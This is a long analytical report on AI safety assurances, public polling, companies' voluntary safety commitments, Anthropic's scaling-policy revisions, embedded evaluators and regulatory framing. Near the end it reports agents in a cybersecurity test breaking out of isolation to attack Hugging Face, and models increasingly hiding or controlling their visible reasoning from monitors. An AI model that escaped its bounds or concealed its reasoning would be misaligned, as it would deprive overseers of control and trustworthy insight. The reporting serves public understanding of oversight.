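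Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons (2012) found both reactions in one experiment. Participants read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some then read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others read that it probably would but might not. The first group liked the idea more than people who read nothing about the likelihood of a change, and the second group liked it less. Psychologists call the second group's reaction reactance, which is resistance to threats to one's freedom.

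In 2018 Laurin published three field studies of attitudes to expected changes: a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People viewed each change more favourably once it had taken effect, even though they had already known it was coming.

If AI worked the same way, people would like it more when they believed nobody could stop it, and less when they believed a vote could. Releasing a model would change more minds than predicting its release, which would give companies a reason to release products before legislators decided whether to allow them.

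No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions for AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable are keener to develop it quickly. This fits the predictions, but enthusiasm for AI could also make it seem inevitable. A speed limit is also a poor stand-in for AI, because drivers know what it will require and when it will start, whereas the claim that advanced AI is inevitable specifies neither.

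### Polls and votes

Polls show that most people are not content to let AI companies supervise themselves, so safety assurances have not worked as well as some critics fear. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals, they picked those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

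The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI among both Democrats and Republicans. According to Gallup, Americans want their country to advance in AI but also favour safety rules and testing by independent experts. This is close to the conditional acceptance that Amodei defends, but many of the AI industry's existing guardrails are voluntary.

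In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 39% of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. The institute calls this "a serious problem" because distrust slows the adoption of useful AI. It treats public trust as a way to increase AI use, as the critics say the industry does. That is reasonable if the systems deserve the trust. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a large majority of AI users supported slowing AI development and said this would help build trust. A slowdown can therefore also work as an assurance, so Amodei's pacing proposals might win his company support whether or not they made anyone safer.

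These polls show that assurances have not persuaded most people to leave safety to the companies. The assurances may still have had some effect, since even more people might have wanted strict rules without them.

One question in the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that guardrails can weaken opposition to building data centres. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the poll offered safety standards as an alternative, and only 6% wanted to allow them with no rules for AI. Critics could see this as evidence that guardrails lead people to accept, with conditions, what they would otherwise refuse. But some people may have chosen a ban at first only because their preferred option was missing. The 19-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, given the margin of error of 4.2 points, though adding an option to a question usually takes some support from the others.

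Opposition to data centres was widespread before the autumn of 2026. In February and March that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 Americans and found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. On 3 November, ten states had 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota.

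These votes are strong evidence that the industry lacks general consent to build wherever it likes. They are weaker evidence about safety assurances, because opponents mostly complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which guardrails such as a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon do not address. The measures also came from places where opposition was already organised enough to put a question on the ballot.

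The results fit the research on inevitability, since a town can refuse a data centre much more easily than a country can refuse AI. They also fit the simpler explanation that people object to noisy buildings that use a lot of water near their homes. Many of those who voted against a data centre probably use chatbots. People who find AI useful can grant it what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy and still think its builders are behaving badly.

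### Filter cigarettes and seat belts

Even if an assurance raises acceptance, whether it misleads people depends on how well the protection works. Cigarettes and cars are useful comparisons because researchers have had decades to count deaths from both.

In the early 1950s, studies linking smoking to lung cancer frightened many Americans, and cigarette sales fell. Tobacco companies promoted filtered cigarettes, which grew from about 1% of the American market in 1950 to roughly half by the end of the decade. Consumption recovered from about 3,500 cigarettes per adult a year in 1954 to a peak of more than 4,300 in 1963. Advertising and rising incomes may explain part of the recovery, so it does not prove that filters kept people smoking. But many smokers switched to filtered cigarettes because they thought they were safer.

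They were mostly wrong. Filters and later "low-tar" designs reduced the tar that laboratory smoking machines measured, but people took bigger or more frequent puffs than the machines to get the nicotine they wanted. For several years in the 1950s, the filter in Kent cigarettes contained asbestos. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed fifty years of changes in cigarette design and found no evidence that they had benefited public health.

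Seat belts, by contrast, work. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety devices led people to drive more dangerously, which would have made belts more like filters, but later research found that belts save many lives overall. Yet in the early 1980s, more than a decade after the law began requiring belts in American cars, only about one person in seven wore them. Most people started wearing them after states made it compulsory.

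Popularity was a poor guide to safety in both cases, since the public rushed to buy a protection that did not work and neglected one that did. Laboratory tests were also a poor guide to how well filters worked, because smokers adapted to the filters. People who want to misuse an AI model will likewise adapt to its guardrails.

For common harms, researchers could evaluate AI guardrails much as they evaluated seat belts, by counting frauds or injuries with and without the guardrails. They cannot do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, so assurances about such risks must rest on tests and arguments. This makes it harder for the public to tell whether a guardrail reduces the risk or only reassures them.

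### An experiment that could settle the claim

A better experiment would vary both the assurance and the strength of the protection behind it. Participants would read about an AI company that was about to train a more capable model. Half would also read a warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. Each half would then split into four groups:

- The first would read no assurance.
- The second would read that the company had promised to stop if its tests showed serious danger.
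- The third would read the same promise, with a note that the company could change it at any time.
- The fourth would read that a regulator would inspect the tests and could stop the training.

If support were higher with the bare promise than in the first group, that would show that assurances increase acceptance. If support then fell sharply among people who read the note, the bare promise must have raised support more than people thought justified once they knew its terms. This would test whether assurances raise acceptance too far without the researchers having to decide how much acceptance is right. Comparing the two halves would show whether assurances work better after a warning.

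Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that trust in AI takes different forms and varies between systems, people and contexts. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether people trust the company, would use its model, want the training to go ahead, and would support a law to stop it. They should repeat the questions a month later, because an effect of safety assurances that disappears within days is unlikely to influence legislation.

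Studies should also measure what people do. Nearly 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one on the website. Offering respondents real petitions for and against a pause would be a stricter test than asking for their opinion.

The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for the training, if about half the people in one group supported it. Eight groups would require about 12,500 people, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Detecting a 5-point difference between an assurance's effect with the warning and its effect without it would take twice as many. Real signatures are rare, so detecting a fall from 3% to 2% would take about 3,800 people per group.

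A second experiment could test the effect of inevitability by telling some people that the training was certain to go ahead and others that legislators would soon vote on it. Based on the speed-limit study, support should be higher in the first group.

Participants in either experiment would already have spent years hearing about the dangers of AI and the industry's precautions. One more paragraph might change little even if the earlier messages had changed a great deal, so finding no effect would not show that the industry's earlier assurances had none. Researchers could run a test in a more ordinary political setting by working with a campaign before a ballot measure on a data centre. They would send an accurate leaflet about AI safety standards to households in randomly chosen voting districts, then compare the vote there with the vote in other districts. Data centres are only one part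 of AI development, but they are one of the few on which Americans can vote directly.

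## Whether announced guardrails hold when they become costly

Whether people trust a company's assurances too much depends partly on whether the company keeps them. AI companies have announced limits on their own conduct since at least 2018, and some of those limits have since become expensive enough to test whether the companies will keep them.

### What makes a promise binding

Sociologists use the term decoupling for formal policies that leave an organisation's practice unchanged. In a 1977 article, Meyer and Rowan described how an organisation adopts a policy because outsiders expect one, then keeps the policy away from any work it might disrupt. In the 1990s James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American companies announced plans to tie their chief executives' pay to long-term results and then made little use of them. Investors still tended to welcome the announcements.

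A policy can also fail even when everyone follows it. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described organisations that carry out their policies without achieving the policies' purpose. Tobacco companies in the 1950s, for example, did put filters on their cigarettes, but without making them safe. An AI company might likewise run every test it promised and still miss the danger.

A promise needs a clear trigger, an outside check and a penalty for breach to hold under pressure. Suppose a restaurant owner promises to close whenever her kitchen is unsafe. She has promised very little until "unsafe" is defined, for example as a fridge warmer than 8°C. An inspector must be able to come in and check the temperature, and she must face a fine or lose her licence if she stays open with a warm fridge. Who can change the rule also matters. If she can raise the limit to 12°C on the morning of a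 heatwave, she can serve spoiled chicken without breaking her promise.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software analysed drone footage.

Keeping the pledge meant giving up military business. Google let the Maven contract expire, and that October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required certifications.

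In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. OpenAI had dropped a blanket ban on military uses from its terms a year earlier.

Google openly rewrote its policy instead of keeping the text and ignoring it, so its reversal was not decoupling. The pledge had a fairly clear trigger, and it held for more than six years. But the closest thing to an enforcer was a workforce willing to protest. No outsider could inspect Google's contracts, and nothing stopped the company from changing the rule.

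### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

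A zero here means that outsiders could find no evidence of the promised protection. The protection may still exist, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. But the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check, even when the company is keeping it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris the following February. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would choose for itself.

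Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so even the leaders could have improved by copying their rivals. These grades measure the quality of the documents, not whether the companies followed them.

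Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company denied this. The letter was close to the heaviest penalty available, because the commitments contain no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken them.

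### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and it has published every version of its own promise to pause development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a model with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, would require a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as stating that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models outran the protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment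 not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's (2026) log of the policy's history lists several small departures from the policy in its first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a list of its own lapses, which few companies do. But several times when its practice fell short of a rule, it loosened the rule.

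Anthropic also narrowed a security standard on 14 May 2025 so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company first applied the standard later that month. It argued that very few employees could manage such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. That may well be right, but an outside regulator would have asked why the standard had to change just before it took effect.

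The main change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic has revised the text four times since. The table compares the last version before that change with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment of the dangerous model | Delay promised only in situations that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |
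| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required, though largely undefined | Recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Plans for improving safety | Requirements to meet before going further | Some fixed protections, plus public goals on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

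Anthropic's promise to delay now covers two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, what it calls a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match their precautions, and delay if necessary.

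Suppose that Anthropic and one careless rival are both three months away from such a model. Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival has no strong safeguards, so the policy requires no delay. People who fear a race worry most about this situation. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and the delays it announced in November as part of its pacing proposal show that it sometimes will, but the policy doesn't commit it to doing so.

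The trigger has also been hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, a model counted as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counted if progress had doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. The July text adds that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and keeps progress steady. It is up to Anthropic to determine whether the acceleration Amodei described in September amounts to a doubling.

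### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections that later models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

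The company could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also claimed some successes for the old policy, saying that it had pushed the company to build better filters against biological misuse, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks.

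These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful company stops, the careless ones set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has thus made the inevitability claim part of its policy. The claim may be correct, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that no company had yet had to choose between pausing alone and carrying on, so it withdrew the promise before the situation it was meant for had arisen.

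Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. A reader replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

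Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy in its text while staff encouraged people to treat it as a firm promise. On that evidence, some people, including specialists who had discussed the policy with the company, had more confidence in it than its terms justified. Anthropic had also signed a commitment in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. That commitment had no exception for competition, so the change is hard to reconcile with it.

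The new version has some advantages. Anthropic must now state when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to rivals, the chief executive can no longer approve the risk report without the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

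California now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that such laws let each company decide which risks are tolerable and then hold it to its own decision. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework while the wider system remains unsafe. Anthropic meets the legal requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework the weaker of the two and says it contains nothing binding about models that the company uses internally. The fines are also small compared with the possible gains. If releasing a model a month early brought in $500 million, the largest fine for one violation would be 0.2% of that amount.

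### Costs that companies have accepted

Calvin's criticism came in an exchange that also produced the best list of evidence for the other side. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of complaints about a leaked draft bill, which the company had circulated among a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that even offering such a text as a starting point was a bad sign.

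Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things that made him doubt its talk of caution. In Mowshowitz's account, four concerned speed: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two concerned the weakened scaling policy and the separate compliance framework. The other three were a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

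Amodei answered two days later. He said the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing, and he defended the two policy documents as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then listed nine choices from the past year that he said had been costly. Four were the biological safeguards, the delay to Anthropic's Mythos models, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the company's help in passing California's safety law, SB 53, though he said it had argued for a stronger version. The other five were *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a dispute with the Pentagon over military use, support for export controls on chips, long reports on its models' risks, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

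Most of these choices involved some sacrifice, but only a few test whether an announced guardrail holds. The clearest test is Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026. Anthropic kept these two narrow limits despite serious consequences, but that same month it dropped its broader promise to pause, before keeping it had required any sacrifice. One possible explanation is that it is far easier to tell whether a customer wants an autonomous weapon than whether a model has passed a threshold of danger, so staff and customers would notice if the company gave way on weapons.

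Anthropic had the Mythos models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners working on cyber defence. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, by Anthropic's own account. However, a company can still use a model in its own research while delaying its release, so a delay protects the public from misuse by customers more than it slows the AI race.

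Masnick (2026) placed the early publicity about Mythos somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. Anthropic kept to its plan of waiting for better safeguards before the wider release, but those safeguards were still flawed. Masnick recounts that within about a week of the release, somebody found a jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to the new models. Access returned on 1 July.

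OpenAI also gave up a planned product when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended to launch in October 2026, after its researchers raised safety concerns. *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), from the machine-run digest The Stochastic Parrot, gives this account and found that reports from 15 news outlets agreed on the facts. A company that cared only about appearances would more likely have launched the model and praised its safeguards.

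Amodei's support for SB 53 may matter most in the long run, because a company cannot repeal a state law when its priorities change. The leaked bill alarmed Calvin for the same reason. Anthropic had helped create one of the few outside checks on its own conduct, and its draft bill would have removed part of the states' power to impose others.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious new check is the embedded evaluator, the first step in Amodei's September plan. It addresses a weakness in earlier testing, when outside evaluators mostly saw finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring as well as the models themselves.

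Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with "employee-like access". The company has given the team's six members equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, though the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

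OpenAI's version is weaker. Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive. The four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

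Within three weeks, Apollo Research and OpenAI were in dispute over access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had described a team of six who would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

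Whoever is right about the scope, the public knows about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right let Apollo make its disappointment public, which embarrassed OpenAI, but it did not get Apollo access.

Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work without government enforcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He expects pay to corrupt a voluntary version. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting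 firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

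The companies have addressed part of this concern. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could slow the movement of staff between evaluators and the companies they assess. METR's record also counts against the suspicion that it will assess its hosts too favourably. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After seeing unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

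Anthropic's policy does not oblige the company to change course when a reviewer disagrees with it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Evaluators provide the outside check that earlier promises lacked, but only a regulator or a court can penalise a company for what evaluators find. Amodei's November proposals would give regulators that power.

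### Safeguards that fail without a broken promise

Even a company that honours every commitment may have unreliable guardrails. In July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Nobody had decided to release anything, so a promise to test models before release would have made no difference. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem.

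The incident shows that the failures of many agents can be connected, although a single case cannot show how often such safeguards fail. Singhal observes that copies of a model share its defects, a problem engineers call common-mode failure. A company that uses one copy of a model to watch another may therefore gain little protection.

Safeguards can also weaken as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and can better control what their visible reasoning reveals. Reading that reasoning has been one of the main ways of supervising AI, and the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace it. Monitoring that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, even if the company keeps the same policy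 and its staff follow it. A safety framework gives useful assurance only if somebody retests the safeguards on each new model and the company waits for the results.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the state wins, a court will have imposed a financial penalty for a failed guardrail, which none of the voluntary commitments provided for.

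## Whether safety framing narrows the choices of governments

A court can penalise a company after a guardrail fails, but a legislature can decide beforehand whether the company may build or sell the system. Critics of safety framing argue that officials who see their task as making AI safe will debate tests, standards and reports, and will rarely ask whether some systems should exist.

Research on AI policy gives reasons to think that safety framing could narrow the choices of governments. The US record in 2026 is a better test, because that year the government forced a frontier model off the market and members of Congress proposed laws that would let it do so again.

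### "Safe AI" as an anchor

*The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) responded to a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people welcomed this, but Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought the speech had "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". He called it smart politics, because both people who fear extinction and people who fight present harms can support "safe AI". But he argued that this goal leads to standards and reporting requirements, and leaves alone the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

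Chen's evidence is a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised black Americans a "right to safety", meaning freedom from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that condemning lawless violence made lawful violence by the state look legitimate. Policy focused on modernising the police, and many reformers could only ask whether the state had followed proper procedure when it searched, imprisoned or executed people. Chen fears that AI's critics will likewise be able to demand only audits, evaluations and risk mitigation.

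The parallel explains how a word could limit reform, but it doesn't show that this has happened with AI. Truman also faced southern senators who blocked civil rights laws, so modest reforms may have been all he could get. But if Chen's argument is right, safety laws will contain many duties to test and report and few powers to refuse. People can check this by reading the laws.

California offers a partial test. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies to publish and follow safety frameworks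 but does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

The law that survived is the kind Chen predicted. But SB 1047 was also meant to make AI safe, and for that reason it would have forbidden dangerous releases. Newsom justified rejecting this stricter bill with the critics' own complaint about false reassurance.

### Inevitability and exemptions

Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates, argues that recent measures, including the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and President Biden's executive order, either are toothless or exempt the most harmful uses of AI. It attributes the exemptions partly to national security and partly to "a sense of inevitability about widespread AI use". Officials who assume that police and armies will use AI anyway may try to make its use tolerable instead of preventing it.

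The AI Act does exempt military and national security uses altogether, and its ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions, such as searches for missing people. But the essay gives no example of a belief in inevitability producing an exemption that security concerns would not have produced anyway. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and several governments wanted facial recognition for their police.

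The essay also treats the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter as part of the safety narrative it opposes. But the letter called for every laboratory to pause, and the essay calls for "a red line" around areas where AI is unwelcome. People who fear a catastrophe and people who defend human rights both want governments to be able to refuse AI, although they would refuse different things.

### Three stories about AI risk

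*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three stories about AI's future by analysing one manifesto for each. The analysis covers the future each manifesto describes, whose interests and values it puts first, the role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people.

| Story | Text | What it expects | Rules it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligence will destroy humanity unless governments act | An international halt or strict limits, with an "off switch" |
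| Acceleration | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and free markets will bring abundance unless regulators get in the way | As little regulation as possible |
| Present harm | *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute | AI will deepen inequality unless the people it affects gain power over it | Community control, and a right to refuse harmful systems |

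Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They think this hides other options. They want governments to learn from what AI systems actually do, through pilot schemes, records of incidents, and better ways for people to complain and get redress.

"Deterministic" is too strong a word for some of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is urging action, much as a doctor does by saying that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics. Two of the three stories include refusal, so it is hard to argue that talk of danger in itself removes that option. A story in which companies will build powerful AI and governments need only supervise them would remove it, but none of these manifestos contains that story.

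Oldenburg and Papyshev's own remedy may also narrow governments' choices. A government that waits for evidence of harm will learn a lot about biased hiring software, but it may learn too late about a system that escapes control. They reply that governments can treat catastrophes as hypotheses to investigate, as nuclear regulators do when they model rare accidents. They acknowledge that nuclear regulators could learn from accidents that had already happened, and leave open whether the comparison holds.

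Oldenburg and Papyshev also find traces of these stories in policy. Biden's order, for example, set regulatory thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, such as 10²⁶ operations, and so treated a model's size as a measure of its danger. But they say it is unclear how the ideas reached policymakers and do not try to explain how.

### How companies influence AI policy

Research on regulatory capture looks more directly at how ideas reach officials. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a bad law that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is good advice from a company's engineers.

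They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in Europe. Nobody worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed people a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers:

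- **Agenda-setting** (15 interviews): companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss.
- **Advocacy** (13): they lobby through private meetings, dinners and trade associations.
- **Academic capture** (10): they fund university research or supply the computing power it needs.
- **Information management** (9): they withhold facts about their systems and publicise flattering ones.
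- **Status** (7): officials defer to executives because of their technical or social standing.
- **Media capture** (7): they pay for sponsored content, host events with news outlets and build relationships with journalists.

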